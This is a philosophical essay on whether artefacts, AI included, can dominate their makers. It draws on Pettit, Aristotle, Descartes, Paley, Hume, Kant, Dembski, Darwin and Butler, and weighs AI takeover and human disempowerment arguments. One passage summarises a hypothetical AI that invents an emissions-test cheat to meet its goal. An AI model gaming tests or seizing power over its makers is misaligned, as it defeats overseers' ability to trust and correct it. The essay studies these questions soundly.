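# Whether artefacts without a conscious designer can dominate their creators

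## What the question asks

An artefact is something that exists because of what its makers did, whether or not they planned its details. Axes, windmills and payroll software are artefacts, and so is a neural network whose inner workings nobody designed. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked how far artefacts can act by themselves, and part of that debate is about power. Some people hold that a non-biological technology always depends on a conscious designer (an aware being who intends a purpose for a thing and shapes it to serve that purpose), so it cannot come to dominate the people who made it. Others hold that a system's history does not show what it can do, and that a capable enough system would be an agent in its own right.

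The first position, written out as an argument, goes like this:

1. Every non-biological technology depends on a conscious designer.
2. Whatever depends on a designer cannot have power over that designer.
3. So no non-biological technology can dominate its makers.

The restriction to non-biological technology matters. Sheepdogs and brewer's yeast are also products of human selection, but they feed and reproduce, and few people would say that a dog wants only what its breeder wanted.

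Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 only if "depends" means the same thing in both, and much of the difficulty comes from that condition. Step 2 also seems to rest on the unstated assumption that a thing which depends on a designer is not an agent and that only agents can dominate. So there are three claims to test: that artefacts need a conscious designer, that this need rules out agency, and that it rules out domination. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

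### How present-day defenders put it

Few living writers set the argument out in steps, but Robert Marks, a computer engineer at Baylor University, comes fairly close. In an interview excerpted in Mind Matters' *Can We Write Creative Computer Programs?* (2019), he considered whether AI could advance beyond humans. He answered that writing a better program takes creativity, and that any creativity in a program comes from a programmer. *It Comes Naturally*, an article in the magazine Salvo that draws on Marks among others, makes the more general claim that AI will remain "an extension of the intelligence of programmers".

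Marks (2017), in *Not to Worry–AI Isn’t Going to Take Over*, applies the idea to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that sets out to kill the astronauts because they are interfering with the mission. He blames careless programming by whoever failed to specify that human beings mattered more than the mission. Evolutionary programs, which generate many candidate solutions and keep the best, can surprise their own authors. In *Computers can develop creative solutions on their own!*, Marks answers that the chosen solution may be unexpected but falls within a range the programmers built in.

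But Marks bases his confidence mostly on the limits of computation. Alan Turing's abstract machine of the 1930s could do anything a modern computer can, given enough time, and Turing proved that some tasks are beyond it. For example, no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Marks thinks consciousness, understanding and creativity are also beyond it. IEEE SMC's *Robert Marks* (2026), a summary of one of his lectures, still rules out emotions, creativity and understanding for any AI, present or future. But in the 2017 article he concedes that if physicists and engineers found a non-computational process in the brain and built a working model of it, the result would be a different kind of machine. He writes, "If we can build a human-like brain, be afraid." Such a brain would have designers, so even on Marks's view, having a designer is not what keeps people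 safe. The argument from dependence therefore has to stand without his main reason for optimism.

Defenders accept that the technology can do harm. The concern in Salvo is that people who have it will rule those who do not, and Mind Matters' *Machines cannot take over* likewise attributes the danger to the machine's owners rather than the machine. This fits step 2 well enough, because on this view the power is real and always belongs to some person.

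### Three kinds of dependence

A child shows how many things "depends" can mean.

- **Dependence of origin:** the thing would not have come to exist without its makers. Nobody outgrows this one. A person of eighty still owes her existence to her parents.
- **Dependence of upkeep:** the thing stops working unless people go on supplying, repairing or copying it. An infant dies without care. A grown woman needs farmers and doctors, but she no longer needs her parents in particular.
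- **Dependence of purpose:** whatever the thing is for, or aims at, comes from its makers' intentions. Parents may want an heir or another pair of hands for the farm, and the child may turn out to want neither.

If step 2 is about origin, it is false as a general claim. A daughter who controls her elderly father's money and decides where he lives has power over a man without whom she would not exist. A defender can correctly reply that children are not artefacts, but then the argument depends on some feature of artefacts other than their origin, and the defender must explain what it is.

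The upkeep version is stronger, since people who can stop supplying electricity or spare parts have some power over a machine, though they may not be able to use it. Roman slaveholders depended on food that slaves had grown, yet the relation is still the standard example of domination. So upkeep protects the makers only if they can withdraw it in time, if they would accept the harm to themselves, and if nobody else steps in to supply it. Step 1 also needs rewording on this version, because the people who keep a machine running are often not the people who designed it. The step then becomes a forecast, since machines need human upkeep today and the argument requires that they always will.

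Purpose is the hardest of the three to assess. If a machine's makers gave it every aim it has, there is some sense in which its power is theirs. HAL is an awkward case for this view. Even if Marks is right that nothing in HAL is foreign to its programming and that the programmer is to blame, the astronauts are no safer. The programmer can be to blame without being in control. A defender could adopt a stronger reading, in which a machine's aims follow what its makers want *now* and would change as soon as they changed their minds. Step 2 is then close to true by definition, and the argument depends on step 1, which has become an ambitious claim about engineering.

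### Two readings of "without a conscious designer"

People who reject step 1 say that artefacts can exist without a conscious designer, but "without a conscious designer" is ambiguous too. It can mean that no one planned the artefact's details, as with a newly trained neural network whose makers are still around but didn't choose its internal settings. It can also mean that the artefact goes on working after its designer has gone, as with an old church clock whose designer planned every wheel but died centuries ago.

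Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes top-down systems, which follow rules a developer wrote, from bottom-up systems, which learn to make decisions using a learning algorithm and an environment the developer supplies. This distinction helps with the planning reading. It bears on dependence of purpose, because it is hard to intend details one has never seen, though Marks would answer that the makers still fixed the range. The survival reading bears on upkeep, which is a separate matter. A clock may outlast its maker regardless of whose purposes it serves, and a network may fail within a week if left unattended even though nobody planned its details.

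In an in-between case, one machine designs another. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, start from the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which software detected when a car was undergoing an official test and cut its emissions only then. They imagine that the company replaces its engineers with an AI, gives it the goal of passing the test cheaply, and gets the same cheat without any human having planned it. They regard the managers, AI and software as jointly producing the fraud, and think that holding the AI responsible would make no sense and do no good. This is a careful version of dependence of purpose, because the managers' goal started the process. But the argument was meant to settle who is responsible for a wrong, and it leaves open whether the managers could have stopped the AI.

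### Outperforming, displacing and ruling over

A chess program dominates every human player in the sporting sense of outperforming them, but this gives it no power over anyone. Marks expects algorithms to go on replacing travel agents and toll collectors, but displacing workers is also different from having power over them.

Ruling over someone involves what political theorists call power-over, roughly the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that power-over can be harmless, as when a basketball coach directs a team with its consent and for its benefit. He reserves "domination" for illegitimate power-over and distinguishes it from incapacitation, which is losing the ability to build a flourishing life, and disenfranchisement, which is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Enough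 displacement could lead to disenfranchisement without anyone receiving an order.

Much of what the defenders say concerns outperforming creators rather than dominating them. The Mind Matters list credits the software engineer François Chollet with the view that an intelligence cannot design one greater than itself. Even if he is right, a limit on intelligence is not obviously a limit on power, since rulers have seldom been the cleverest people in their countries. It would, however, make power harder to seize.

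### Pettit's account of domination

Much recent philosophical work on domination starts from Philip Pettit, who revived the Roman republican idea that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's 1997 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "on an arbitrary basis", in some of the choices open to the other.

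Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines interference as removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. Power is "arbitrary" if its holder can interfere more or less at will, unchecked; the term carries no moral judgement. The holder can dominate without using the power. An employer who could sack a worker for speaking out on politics dominates her even if the employer lets her speak, because she speaks by permission. Sparrow applies this to machines, arguing that a superintelligent AI devoted to human welfare would still dominate people if it could override them and they could not resist.

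If the mere capacity to interfere counts as domination, domination may be everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), revised in 2025, collects the objections, including the gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours but never would. Pettit accepts some of these results. He has said that loving parents in a state of nature dominate their children, so in the example of the child, the makers at first dominate the one they made. Andreas Schmidt has argued that two evenly matched gunslingers dominate each other, since either could end all the other's choices by killing him. If so, a machine that depends on people for upkeep could dominate them even while they could cut off its power. Critics answer that domination was always a complaint about unequal standing, and that the gunslingers are equals.

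For Pettit, a dominator must be an individual or collective agent and must be aware of its power, because someone who does not know that she has the means to interfere is in practice unable to do so. Bad weather can ruin a life, but it does not dominate anyone because it is not an agent. On this account, showing that artefacts are never agents would be enough to show that they cannot dominate anyone.

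Other theorists drop the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the nineteenth-century labour republicans, who saw domination in the structure of capitalism as well as in particular bosses. It also gives a present-day example, a warehouse where an algorithm sets workloads and cuts the hours of anyone who falls behind, with no one to appeal to. Pettit's side replies that people dominate *through* such systems, and Salvo and Mind Matters say much the same about owners. This reply is convincing as long as the warehouse owner can switch the software off, but it would be less convincing if nobody could.

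For that reason, "domination" from here on concerns only who holds control. It means lasting power, which the makers cannot take back, over outcomes that matter to them. This excludes the gentle giant, because his neighbours can call the police. The definition may also include some dull cases, such as a power grid that a country can no longer do without, although the grid seems to do nothing like choosing.

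### Agents, and why consciousness is a separate question

In this report, an agent is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on its goals. A chess program that compares moves by their likely results is an agent within the game, but a simple thermostat is not, because it switches at a set temperature without comparing options. This definition is close to what Bales calls a goal-driven system. It matters for power because a system that chooses actions for their results can try another route when people block the first.

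Writers use both looser and stricter definitions of agency. Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* quotes the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which says agents "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". That definition probably covers thermostats. The stricter tradition that follows the philosopher Donald Davidson requires an agent to have beliefs and desires that cause its behaviour in the right way, and Longin judged in 2020 that no artificial system met that standard. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that artefacts have causal agency but hold that talk of artefacts' intentions is metaphor. Others require an agent to maintain its own existence, or to have autonomy in the philosophical sense of self-rule.

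Can a system be an agent if a designer has shaped it? Wong considers the view that artificial agency is parasitic on human agency, and observes that a parasitic agent can still act. Sparrow raises a narrower doubt about whether an AI hardwired never to want certain things would be an agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most people cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent. Luck's point seems right when one desire is missing, but less certain when very many are.

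None of this mentions experience. One can establish that a chess program selects moves by their expected results without settling whether it feels anything. A link between experience and agency is a substantive thesis that needs its own defence, though some philosophers hold that real agency takes understanding or a mind, and Marks treats the absence of consciousness as a reason not to fear a takeover. Pettit requires a dominator to be aware of its power, but this does not obviously supply that defence. His reason is that an agent cannot use means it does not know it has, which is a point about information. He also counts collective bodies as possible dominators, though few people suppose that a company feels anything beyond what its staff feel.

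In the argument from dependence, "conscious" describes the designer. A person could believe that every artefact has a conscious designer and that no artefact will ever be conscious, and still think step 2 is false.

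## Makers and made things before Darwin

The belief that a made thing ranks below its maker is much older than computers. Writers have defended it on several independent grounds, though some of the best-known arguments are not about rank.

### Aristotle's buried bed

In *Physics (Selections)*, Aristotle sorts things by where their changes begin. An animal or a plant has within itself a source of moving and resting, of growing and shrinking, and so do the simple materials, which for him were earth, fire, air and water. A bed or a coat has no such source. A dropped bed falls because wood is heavy, not because it is a bed.

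Aristotle borrows an example from the sophist Antiphon. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. Antiphon took this to show that a thing's real nature is its material, and that the arrangement a carpenter gives it is incidental. Aristotle replies that a human being, unlike a bed, comes from another of its kind, shape included, so a human's shape has as good a claim to be its nature as its flesh does.

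A doctor who cures himself looks like an awkward case because the source of the change is inside the thing that changes. Aristotle replies that the man cures as a doctor and is cured as a patient, and just happens to be both. A defender of step 1 could likewise say that a self-repairing robot's tools and the arm they mend just happen to be in one body. This seems less plausible for the robot, since the tools' position is not a coincidence if the robot's builders put them there for that purpose.

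The contrast between beds and people supports dependence of origin. It also gives some support to dependence of upkeep, because a bed cannot grow and so cannot regrow a leg. But the line depends on where the productive source lies, not on the material, so the restriction to "non-biological" technology in step 1 does not come from Aristotle. He says that if the shipbuilder's art were in the wood, it would produce the same results by nature. By that test, a machine that made others of its own kind would seem to belong with the oak tree, even if people had built the first one.

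Aristotle does not think that purpose always needs a conscious designer. He holds that spiders and swallows act for an end when they build, though they do not deliberate, and that plants do too when they grow leaves that shade their fruit. He knew of an alternative, which he links to the earlier philosopher Empedocles, in which teeth and other parts arose without purpose, the creatures whose parts happened to fit together survived, and the others died out. Aristotle rejects it because he thinks chance results do not repeat as regularly as teeth, which come up in the same way nearly every time. His objection works if every creature is a fresh accident, but it is much weaker if creatures inherit the arrangements that survived.

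He does trace the purpose of artefacts to people, but not mainly to their makers. The helmsman, who uses the helm, knows what form it should have and directs the craftsman, who knows which wood to use and how to work it. *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (Koslicki, 2023) discusses a modern counterpart, the suggestion that Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing. If so, later users changed what telephones are for without asking him. The helm example already made it doubtful that an artefact's purpose depends on its maker's intentions in particular.

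None of these passages ranks the bed below the carpenter. Aristotle does rank people in the *Politics*, where he calls a slave a living tool. He remarks that if shuttles could weave by themselves, on command or by anticipating what was wanted, masters would not need slaves. The automatic shuttle is still a servant, and he does not ask what would happen if it stopped obeying, though slave owners faced that question in practice. *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* (Neven, Read and Rees, 2021), a paper by two technologists and a philosopher, reports that Greek philosophers thought poorly of craftsmen. It traces this attitude as far as the English mathematician John Dee, who in 1570 described a mechanic as a workman whose skill lacks mathematical demonstration. If makers themselves had such low standing, ranking an artefact below its maker would have meant little.

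Christian writers placed Aristotle's self-movers in a hierarchy of created things. Catholic World Report's *When Machines Are Wiser than their Programmers*, by the theologian Jared Staudt, applies a thirteenth-century version to computers. Thomas Aquinas argued that anything moved by something else must be traced back to a thing that moves itself, and that only beings with intellect and will are masters of their own acts. Staudt concludes that computers are not "self-activating" and that their intelligence points back to their programmers. But Aquinas also held that God created human beings and that they move themselves, so on his view having a maker does not prevent a thing from being a self-mover. Staudt therefore has to show that humans, unlike God, cannot make one. For this he relies on a separate argument, that a computer has no spiritual soul.

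### Descartes on causes and their effects

In the Third Meditation (1641), Descartes states a general principle that would put makers above made things. He holds that there must be at least as much reality in the "efficient and total cause" of a thing as in the thing itself, because otherwise the surplus would have come from nothing. It follows, he says, that the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect.

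"Reality" here comes in degrees. Descartes calls a shape or a colour a mode, a way for a thing to be, and it has less reality than the thing itself. A finite substance, such as a stone or a human mind, has more reality than a mode, and an infinite substance, which is God, has the most. A cause must contain whatever is in its effect either "formally", meaning it actually has the same feature, or "eminently", which scholars usually take to mean it has the feature in some higher form. Descartes says, for example, that only something containing everything in a stone can produce the stone, and that heat must come from something of at least as perfect an order as heat.

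Descartes used the principle to argue for God's existence. He extended it from things to ideas, arguing that an idea's cause must have at least as much reality as what the idea represents, and that a finite mind could not have produced the idea of an infinite being by itself. Johannes Caterus, a Dutch priest, objected that an idea's content is nothing outside the mind and needs no cause. In his reply, part of which appears in *From Objection I (Caterus)*, Descartes considers someone who has in mind a highly intricate machine. He argues that we can fairly ask where the intricacy came from, and that saying minds have ideas does not answer the question. The person may have seen such a machine, know a great deal of mechanics, or have an intellect subtle enough to invent it unaided, but in every case the cause must contain all the intricacy that the idea does.

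This is about as close as Descartes comes to saying that a machine cannot outdo its designer, but it is not very close, because he is explaining the idea in the inventor's head. If nobody has had an idea of a machine's details, as with a newly trained neural network, there is no such idea to explain. The general principle might still apply to the finished machine, but it is unclear whether it covers abilities.

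If degrees of reality are what count, Descartes's principle that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect probably does not rule out a machine that surpasses its maker. A watch and a watchmaker are both finite, and Descartes remarks in the Third Meditation that he and a stone, though very different, are both substances. On that scale, the principle would prevent a finite being from creating an infinite one, but not from building a machine that lifts more, calculates faster or plans better than its builder.

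The examples of the stone and the heat suggest another reading, on which the cause must already contain each feature of the effect. This reading covers abilities, but it looks false. Rubbing two cold sticks together produces heat, and a watch keeps time better than any watchmaker can by counting. Descartes could say that the watchmaker contains accurate timekeeping eminently, since he knows how to produce it. But if being able to produce a thing is enough for containing it, then every cause contains its effects and the principle no longer rules anything out. A person who built a machine far more capable than herself would already have contained its abilities eminently.

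In the Second Objections, which the friar Marin Mersenne collected, Descartes's critics object that sun, rain and earth seem to produce flies, although flies are alive and their causes are not. (Most people then believed in spontaneous generation.) Descartes answers that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, or, if they have one, that sun, rain and earth cannot be their whole cause. His answer is consistent, because the principle was always about the *total* cause. But a principle about total causes is nearly useless for ranking a machine below its designer. The total cause of a chess program includes electricity, whoever invented the computer, and centuries of other people's chess. Together these may contain as much perfection as the program does, even if the programmer loses to it every time.

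Descartes does not seem to have applied the principle to skills himself. In the *Discourse on Method* (1637) he accepts that machines may do many things as well as people, or better. He thought they could still be recognised by their failure at other things, because reason is an all-purpose instrument and a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action. This argument concerns the limits of mechanism, and it would be equally strong or weak if machines had no makers. In Neven and colleagues' historical account, Descartes raised the status of the people who build machines but left the machines without reason.

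The causal principle therefore supports the claim that a made thing depends on its maker for its origin, and a ranking of the two on a scale that has little to do with power. The principle still remained influential for a long time, and in the twentieth century the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby tried to answer it directly.

### Paley's watch and Hume's ship

William Paley, an English clergyman, opened his *Natural Theology* of 1802 with a watch lying on a heath. He argued that anyone who examined it would see that its parts fit together to tell the time and would infer that somebody had designed it. He wanted his readers to draw the same inference about eyes and muscles. The obvious difficulty is that living things, unlike watches, come from other living things. Paley addressed this in his second chapter by supposing that the finder discovers that the watch also produces other watches, using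 a mould, or a set of lathes and files, inside its case.

Paley thinks the finder should now be more confident that the watch had a designer, because a watch that can also make other watches shows greater skill. The parent watch is in some sense the maker of its offspring, but not in the way that a carpenter makes a chair, because the parent did not work out how the parts should serve their use. A stream may grind corn, he says, but nobody would conclude that the stream built the mill. Nor does a longer series of watches explain their arrangement any better than a short one if no watch in the series supplies an explanation, just as a hanging chain needs something to hold it up however many links it has.

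Paley concedes that the watch on the heath was probably not made directly by a craftsman. The designer is only its remote origin, and need not maintain the watches as long as they keep producing replacements. But the plan and its purpose still come from the designer. Paley's argument is therefore mainly that the watch depends on a designer for its purpose, and only remotely for its origin. The argument doesn't require the designer to control the watch, and it would be just as strong if the designer had died before the second watch appeared.

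It also assumes that the copying adds nothing. If the copies varied, and some variants lasted longer or produced more offspring than others, the parts of the hundredth watch might suit their use in ways that nobody had planned in the first. Darwin made essentially that reply about living things in 1859.

David Hume had already attacked a different part of the reasoning in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death. Paley knew the book. In Part V, the sceptical character, Philo, imagines someone admiring a fine ship and the carpenter who built it, then finding that the carpenter is "a stupid mechanic" who copied others. The ship was excellent because the trade had improved over many generations through trials, mistakes, corrections and arguments. Philo suggests that many worlds may likewise have been "botched and bungled" before this one.

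Philo is attacking the inference from the quality of the work to the quality of the worker. The carpenter could not have invented his ship, and it contains solutions to problems he may never have noticed, so in that respect it is beyond him. Descartes could correctly reply that the total cause is the whole shipbuilding trade. But a trade is not a mind, and nobody in its history needs to have understood everything that makes the ship good.

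The passage supports the other side less than it may appear to, though. Every shipwright in the story knows that he is building a ship, so Hume leaves dependence of purpose more or less intact. He also leaves dependence of origin intact, but spreads it over many people. He removes only the single superior designer. Hume's trial and error includes deliberation, so his ship is not an example of an artefact without any conscious designer.

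Philo also offers less flattering theories, in which the world was made by several gods working together, by an infant god who abandoned his first attempt, or by an old god who has since died and left it running on the push he gave it. The dead god fits the survival reading of "without a conscious designer". If that theory were true, everything about the world would come from its maker, but he would have no power over it.

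In Part VII of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Philo compares the world to a plant or an animal instead of a machine. He says a tree gives order to the trees that spring from it without knowing anything about order. Paley's self-copying watch works as a reply, whether or not he meant it as one, since he would ask who arranged the first tree. Philo has already answered that, in our experience, reason arises from generation, because every thinking being we have met was born, and we have never seen generation arise from reason. Neither can settle the matter by observation, because neither has seen how the first tree arose.

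### Kant on watches and organisms

Immanuel Kant published the *Critique of Judgment* in 1790, twelve years before Paley's book, and in section 65 he uses a watch to make the opposite comparison. The parts of a watch move one another and exist for one another's sake, but they do not produce one another. A being outside the watch produced it, working from an idea of the whole. A watch therefore cannot replace a missing wheel or repair itself, let alone produce another watch.

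Kant's example of an organism is a tree. It produces other trees of its kind, and it produces itself as it grows by turning what it takes in into its own substance. Its parts also keep each other going, since the tree grows its leaves and would die if it lost them too often. Kant calls an organised being of this sort a natural end, and he sets two conditions for being one. The parts must be what they are only through their relation to the whole, which is also true of a watch. They must also produce one another, so that each is both cause and effect of the others' form. He says a machine has only the power to move, while an organism also has a formative power, which it passes on to matter that did not have it.

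Kant thought human beings cannot help judging organisms as if they had purposes. He took this as a guide for investigating organisms rather than knowledge of how they came about, so he did not conclude that some mind had designed the tree. He was also sure that mechanical explanation would fall short. Neven and colleagues quote his remark that it is absurd to hope for another Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by unplanned natural laws.

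Paley's watch makes more watches, which Kant said no watch could do, but its wheels still do not make one another. If a wheel broke, the lathes inside might make a complete new watch and leave the old one broken. The watch would then reproduce without maintaining itself, so it would meet only part of Kant's standard. People who argue that machines can't maintain themselves because they can't reproduce are relying on the fact that familiar organisms do both.

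Of the older arguments, Kant's best supports dependence of upkeep. A thing whose parts do not replace one another will wear out unless somebody repairs it, and whoever repairs it has some control over it. Kant also makes the watch's purpose external, since the idea of the whole was in the watchmaker. But he was describing the clockwork of his day. A defender could turn his description into a definition, so that nothing counts as a machine if its parts produce one another. Machines would then need outside upkeep by definition, but a factory that built and repaired its own equipment would not be a machine, and the definition would not protect its owners from it. Since the 1970s, theorists have applied Kant's distinction to both organisms and machines and used it to say what an agent is.

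### Dembski's restatement

William Dembski, a mathematician known for defending intelligent design, combines most of these ideas in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, an essay he finished no earlier than March 2024. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a machine that would match and then exceed all human cognitive ability. He argues that nobody will ever build one, and that believing in AGI is a form of idolatry because humans "as creators of technology, are clearly the greater in relation to technology" and AGI would reverse that order.

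Dembski uses "greater" to mean higher in "order of being". He agrees with Descartes that machines can outperform people at particular tasks. Blaise Pascal built a calculating machine in the seventeenth century that may have been better than he was at some arithmetic, but Dembski says nobody would think it exceeded Pascal in its order of being. He defends this ranking largely from theology. He retells Isaiah's story of the craftsman who burns half a log for warmth and worships the other half, and he quotes the seventh-century monk Maximus the Confessor, who reasoned that God is better than the world because God made all things, and made them for his own sake.

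Maximus was writing about a creator who supplies everything, which human makers do not. Dembski recognises this difference when he says it is unsurprising that Isaac Newton surpassed his teacher Isaac Barrow, because a teacher does not make the student everything he is. An engineer does not make a machine everything it is either, since she relies on existing metals, the laws of physics and mathematics that other people worked out. Dembski could reasonably answer that a student brings talents of his own while a machine brings none, and that whatever the machine gets from human work still belongs to humanity at large. But this answer attributes the superiority to the human race rather than to the particular people who made the machine, much as Hume credited the trade rather than the carpenter.

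Dembski's more concrete arguments concern upkeep. He quotes the biologist Michael Denton, who in effect updates Kant. Living things, Denton says, copy themselves, and some regrow from small fragments, but no one expects the pieces of a chopped-up jumbo jet to assemble themselves into miniature jets. Dembski adds that language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) need a continual supply of new material from people. As evidence he cites *The Curse of Recursion*, a paper that found that models trained on text from other models lose the rarer parts of the original data, an effect called model collapse.

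That is evidence about one way of training, and by itself it does not show that every machine will always need human input. Dembski himself describes a partial exception, DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which improved at chess, shogi and Go by playing millions of games against itself, without people intervening as it learned. He replies that this works only where a computer can represent the whole situation neatly and there is a clear measure of good and bad play. He may be right that much of life is not like that. His claim is then about which tasks supply their own feedback, and it can be tested case by case, unlike the claim about orders of being.

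Even if Dembski is right about the order of being, it is hard to see how that order would protect anyone. He mentions the prophet Daniel, whom King Darius had thrown to the lions. Daniel presumably ranked above the lions, but in the Bible he still needed an angel to protect him from them.

The reason Darius could not release Daniel is more awkward for the argument from dependence. Under the law of the Medes and Persians, nobody could revoke a royal decree, including the king who had issued it, so Darius spent the day looking for a way around his own order without success. Dembski tells the story as a warning against systems that people cannot override. He compares it to the bombers in the film *Fail Safe*, which cannot be recalled, and to The DAO, an investment fund that ran on automatic contracts on the Ethereum network and lost 3.6 million units of the network's currency to a hacker. He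 would say that people had given up control they should have kept, and that seems correct in each case. But the decree had a conscious designer, who was alive and wanted it undone. It ranked far below him in the order of being and could bind him without being an agent, although it needed officials willing to carry it out.

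## Design without a designer and Butler's evolving machines, 1859 to the 1920s

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained how living things could look as carefully made as Paley's watch when nobody had made them. Within four years Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, had applied the idea to machines and predicted that they would rule the people who built them. Butler needed premises beyond Darwin's theory to reach that conclusion.

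### How natural selection works

Natural selection happens automatically when the members of a population differ, offspring tend to inherit the differences, and some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a 2021 workshop report, shortens these conditions to "heritable variation in fitness related traits". Chance events can swamp selection even when these conditions are met.

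Suppose one shellfish in a thousand has a hinge that shuts a little tighter, and these shellfish leave 1% more offspring than the others. The ratio of tight hinges to ordinary ones grows by 1% each generation, so after about 700 generations half the population has tight hinges. A rare variant can also die out by chance before it spreads. When another small improvement turns up, it may well occur in a shellfish that already has the first. After enough repetitions the hinge looks planned, though each step required only a chance variation and a difference in numbers of offspring.

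In his 2000 address to the American Philosophical Association, *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses a calculation by William Poundstone to show why the repetition matters. The chance that a monkey typing at random will produce *Hamlet* is 1 in 50, multiplied by itself 150,000 times. The odds of a working eye arising in a single accident would be similarly hopeless. Selection avoids the problem by keeping each small success and starting the next search from there. Inheritance also answers Aristotle's objection about the regularity of teeth.

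Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, quotes Darwin's remark that nobody can any longer argue that an intelligent being must have made the hinge of a bivalve shell, "like the hinge of a door by man". Darwin still accepted, as Paley had, that the door hinge had a designer. Natural selection does not contradict step 1 of the argument from dependence, which covers only non-biological technology. But it removes a common reason for believing step 1, that parts so well suited to a use must come from a mind. The conditions for selection also do not require living material. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* gives words, ideas and computer programs as examples of non-biological things that have some ability to replicate.

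Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether selection gives things real purposes. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, thinks Darwin's theory explains what adaptations are for. *Teleonomy* (2023) mentions the common view that Darwin made all talk of purpose in nature obsolete, and notes that scholars still dispute what he himself thought. On either view, a thing can work well without anyone having intended it to, as the hinge of a shell does.

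### Beverley's complaint

Robert Mackenzie Beverley, one of the angriest early critics of Darwin's theory, saw clearly that it required no conscious designer. In *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* (1867), he complained that under the theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer". He summed it up as the claim that a maker can produce a flawless machine without knowing how to build one. He called this a strange inversion of reasoning, and evidently thought that stating it was enough to refute it.

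Dennett quotes the passage, calling its author MacKenzie, and accepts the description. He says Absolute Ignorance is "fully qualified to take the place of Absolute Wisdom" in every achievement of creative skill. He thinks Darwin overturned the old belief that it takes something cleverer to create a thing. That belief seems obvious because no pot has ever made a potter, and Descartes's principle about causes was a scholarly version of it. Dennett also reproduces a creationist leaflet with questions about whether the reader knows of any building without a builder or any car without a maker, and space to give details.

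Most people would have to leave the space blank. Dennett answers by explaining where builders come from. He calls any product of earlier selection that speeds up later design work a "crane", and he thinks a human mind is a crane made of cranes, which still works by trial and error but much faster than evolution does. He contrasts cranes with "skyhooks", miraculous sources of design that have no such history. On this account, the building had a conscious designer who was produced by a process without one.

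Step 1 still holds, at least for buildings. The general ranking of makers above made things does not, because people can foresee and plan, and the process that produced them could do neither. A defender could correctly object that natural selection was never a conscious designer, so surpassing it is no evidence about whether a machine could surpass an engineer. But the defender is then left with a rule about conscious designers only, without the general principle that used to support it.

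### Butler's successors

Butler arrived in New Zealand in 1859 and read the *Origin* soon afterwards. In June 1863 the Christchurch *Press* printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines", which he signed "Cellarius". In the letter, collected in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler traces all machinery back to the lever, much as a naturalist might trace the vertebrates to a common ancestor, and describes the watch as a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He says that usefulness to people has shaped machines as natural selection has shaped plants and animals. He even finds a rudimentary organ in the tobacco pipe. Early pipes had a broad, flat foot that kept the hot bowl off the table, and it survived in later pipes as a small knob with no function.

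He then says that people are building the creature that will succeed them as ruler of the earth. In time, he thinks, machines will keep people much as people now keep horses and dogs. Butler expects machines to treat people kindly, as farmers look after livestock, because they will need people to fuel them, mend them and build new ones.

This directly challenges the version of step 2 that relies on upkeep. Butler says that if every animal in Great Britain died and all trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, yet the sheep of 1863 had no power over anyone. So people can depend on something without being controlled by it. The comparison has a weakness, though. Unlike sheep, people who tend a machine can know that it depends on them, and they can go on strike.

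Butler comes close to addressing this at the end of the letter. He calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if his readers think this impossible, "this at once proves that the mischief is already done". This tests whether people could take their power back, and domination here means that they could not. As he states it, the test is too easy to fail, because someone who refuses to give up her spectacles would fail it without being ruled by them. But if giving up machines meant that most of a country would starve, it would matter much less whether people were unwilling or unable to do it.

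### Machines as limbs

Two years later Butler contradicted himself in the same newspaper. "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken night's study") says that "a previous correspondent", Butler himself, had been wrong to treat machines as creatures and expect them to triumph. It describes machines instead as limbs that people attach to themselves from outside. Butler calls an umbrella an organ, says that a man's memory goes in his pocket-book, and describes a railway train as a foot that five hundred people may own at once.

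If machines are limbs, humanity cannot lose a struggle with them, because they are part of it, and the people with the most machines have the most power. Butler thought rich and poor differed far more in physical organisation than any of the supposed human races did, since a rich man could sail to England whenever he liked and a poor man could not. He called the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. This is a comic version of the worry in Salvo and Mind Matters that the danger lies with a technology's owners.

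The limb theory works well for umbrellas. But a limb does what its owner wants, so calling a machine a limb assumes that its owner controls it, without giving a reason to think so. Butler's remark that people are themselves "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship" does not quite fit the theory, because although people choose their tools, they are also born among tools that somebody else chose, and grow up shaped by them.

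### The Book of the Machines

Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that had destroyed its advanced machinery some five hundred years before the narrator's visit. Three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", are presented as a translation of the treatise that persuaded people to destroy it. How seriously Butler meant them is hard to know. Reviewers took the chapters as an attack on Darwin, but Butler denied this in a later preface and hinted that he had been illustrating how a writer can misuse an analogy, with some other book in mind. The arguments can still be judged on their merits, whatever he intended.

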